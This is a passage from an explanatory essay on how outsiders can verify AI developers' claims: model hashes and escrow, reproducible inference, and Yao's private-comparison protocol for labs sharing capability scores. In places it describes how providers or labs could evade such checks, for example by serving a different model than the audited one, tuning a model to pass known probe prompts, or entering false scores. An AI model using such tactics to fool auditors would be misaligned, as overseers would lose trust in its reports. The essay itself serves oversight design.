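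Escrow addresses a weakness of Anthropic's vulnerability ledger, which is that the company can leave the report behind a hash unpublished. A developer that has deposited its model in escrow can't simply refuse to reveal it. But the escrow holder becomes an attractive target for thieves, and someone has to decide when the release condition has been met. The check may also come long after customers have moved to a newer model, so it does more to deter false claims than to protect the people who rely on them.

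The hash has to cover more than the weights, or a provider could change a safety filter without changing the hash. Tang compares this to operating systems, whose makers can publish a hash for every component. A similar list for an AI model would show customers which part had changed. Even a harmless software update would change the list, so auditors would have to decide which changes are serious enough to require a new audit.

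A provider could also show the audited model's hash while running a different model. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two ways to detect this. The provider could run the model in hardware that attests to what it has loaded, or outsiders could regularly send the same prompts and look for changes in the replies. Outsiders can send prompts without the provider's help, but a provider that guesses the prompts can tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.

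The recorded run may also be the best of several, because an enclave can't reveal runs that the developer made elsewhere.

### Is repeatable inference available?

Rerunning the tests is most convincing if the released model gives exactly the same replies as before. Models often don't, even with the random choice of words switched off, because computers round fractions and the result depends on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 100 and 0.4 first gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from an idle one. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest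 of the reply may then change too.

Open-source serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang have a setting that keeps the order of calculation fixed, though it slows them down. Solberg's whole-number models don't need a fixed order, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order. If a model chooses words at random, the developer must also record the random values. An escrow holder with the weights, the software and these records could therefore repeat a test exactly. Customers of a closed service can't count on this, because they don't control the software and, as Ristea and Mavroudis found, can't be sure of reaching the same configuration twice.

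### Yao's millionaires' problem

Developers also keep secrets from one another. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists several facts that companies may consider commercially sensitive, including training dates, computing power and the expected ability of the next model. This secrecy can intensify a race, because a lab that doesn't know how far its rivals have got may assume they are ahead and take less care over safety. In a talk, Bricman outlined an idea for a Responsible Pioneer Protocol, which would let each lab learn only whether some competitor is more than, say, 10 percent ahead on an agreed measure. Bricman hopes labs will find it easier to be cautious if they know nobody is far ahead.

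Private comparisons between labs build on a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires compare their wealth in secret. Yao's solution needs no enclave, and it also works for test scores. Suppose Lab A scored 72 percent, Lab B scored 50, 60, 70 or 80 percent, and they want to know whether A is more than 10 percent ahead. The answer is yes if B scored 50 or 60, because 110 percent of 60 is 66, and no if B scored 70 or 80, because 110 percent of 70 is 77. A could put the answers "yes, yes, no, no" into four locked boxes, one for each possible score. B should open only the box for its own score, and A should not see which one that is.

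Yao's method does this with encryption. In this small example, anyone can encrypt a number for A by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. To decrypt, A cubes the result and again takes the remainder. Real keys are hundreds of digits long so that only A can decrypt. B has scored 60, the second value on the list.

1. B picks a random number, 26, and encrypts it, which gives 5. It subtracts 2, its position on the list, and sends 3.
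2. A adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 to this number and gets 4, 5, 6 and 7. It decrypts them to 31, 26, 18 and 13. One of these is B's random number, but A can't tell which.
3. A divides each by 11 and keeps the remainders: 9, 4, 7 and 2. It adds 1 wherever the answer is "yes" and sends 10, 5, 7 and 2.
4. B looks at the second number. Its own 26 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, but A has sent 5. The answer is "yes", so A is more than 10 percent ahead.

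B can't read the other answers, because it doesn't know what those numbers were before A added anything. Without the division by 11, B could encrypt each number again and see whether A had changed it.

A group of labs would need a joint calculation that reveals only whether any lab is far ahead, because separate comparisons between pairs would also reveal which lab it is.

The labs would also need a measure without a ceiling, such as the computing power used in training. On a test with a maximum of 100 percent, a lab that has scored 91 will always get the answer "no", because 110 percent of 91 is more than 100. Although "no" could reassure a lab that feared it was losing, "yes" could make it speed up, so the answer may not make anyone more cautious.

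### Ten answers locate a score among 1,024

One comparison reveals little, but a lab that can repeat it with different inputs can find a rival's exact score. Suppose the rival's score is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and the lab may enter any number as its own. To find out whether the rival's score is above 511, the lab enters 465, because the comparison uses 110 percent of that number, or 511.5, as its threshold. Either answer rules out half of the possible scores. Each further comparison can halve the remainder, so ten are enough to find the exact score, since 2^10 = 1,024. For a benchmark of 500 problems, which has 501 possible scores, nine would be enough.

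To prevent this, each lab could commit to one score per quarter, and the protocol could reject any other input. The labs would also have to keep the margin fixed at 10 percent, because a lab that can vary the margin can run the same search without changing its score.

### What stops a lab from entering a false number?

Yao's method doesn't stop a lab from entering a false score, and because it hides the inputs, the other labs can't tell that the score is false. The most harmful lie would come from a leading lab that enters a low score, so that its rivals get the answer "no" and relax while it pulls further ahead. In the two-lab example, only B learns the answer, and B could also misreport it to A.

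A commitment prevents a lab from changing its score later, but the lab can still commit to a false score. The lab could add a zero-knowledge proof that its committed model earned the score, or an enclave could run both the test and the comparison. Even then, the lab could enter an older model and not disclose its best one. Only someone with wide access inside the company, such as METR had at Anthropic, would have a good chance of noticing.

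If every lab gave the same auditor that access, the auditor could read all the scores and announce the answer without Yao's method. The cryptography is useful when no single auditor has every lab's trust. Belfield notes that passing information through a third party or a government can also ease concerns under competition law, which may restrict what rivals tell each other in private. Sharing only what is necessary can also help, and a single yes-or-no answer is close to the minimum. Labs that agreed to slow down because of the answer might still need legal advice.

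### What outsiders can check

| | What an outsider can check | Whom the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | Where Anthropic cut its report, and what METR was allowed to write about the cuts | METR to judge well, and Anthropic to show it everything important |
| Tang's hashes and escrow | After release, whether the model matches its hash and repeats the recorded replies | Until release, the chip's maker and the escrow holder; also the provider, unless it attests to what customers are using |
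| Responsible Pioneer Protocol | Nothing, unless the labs publish the answer | Every lab to enter a true score for its best model |

Tang's method lets outsiders check the most for themselves, but only after a delay, and only about a model's identity and behaviour. It would not have shown that Anthropic's private estimate was close to two. METR could report that within three months because its staff had read the private version.
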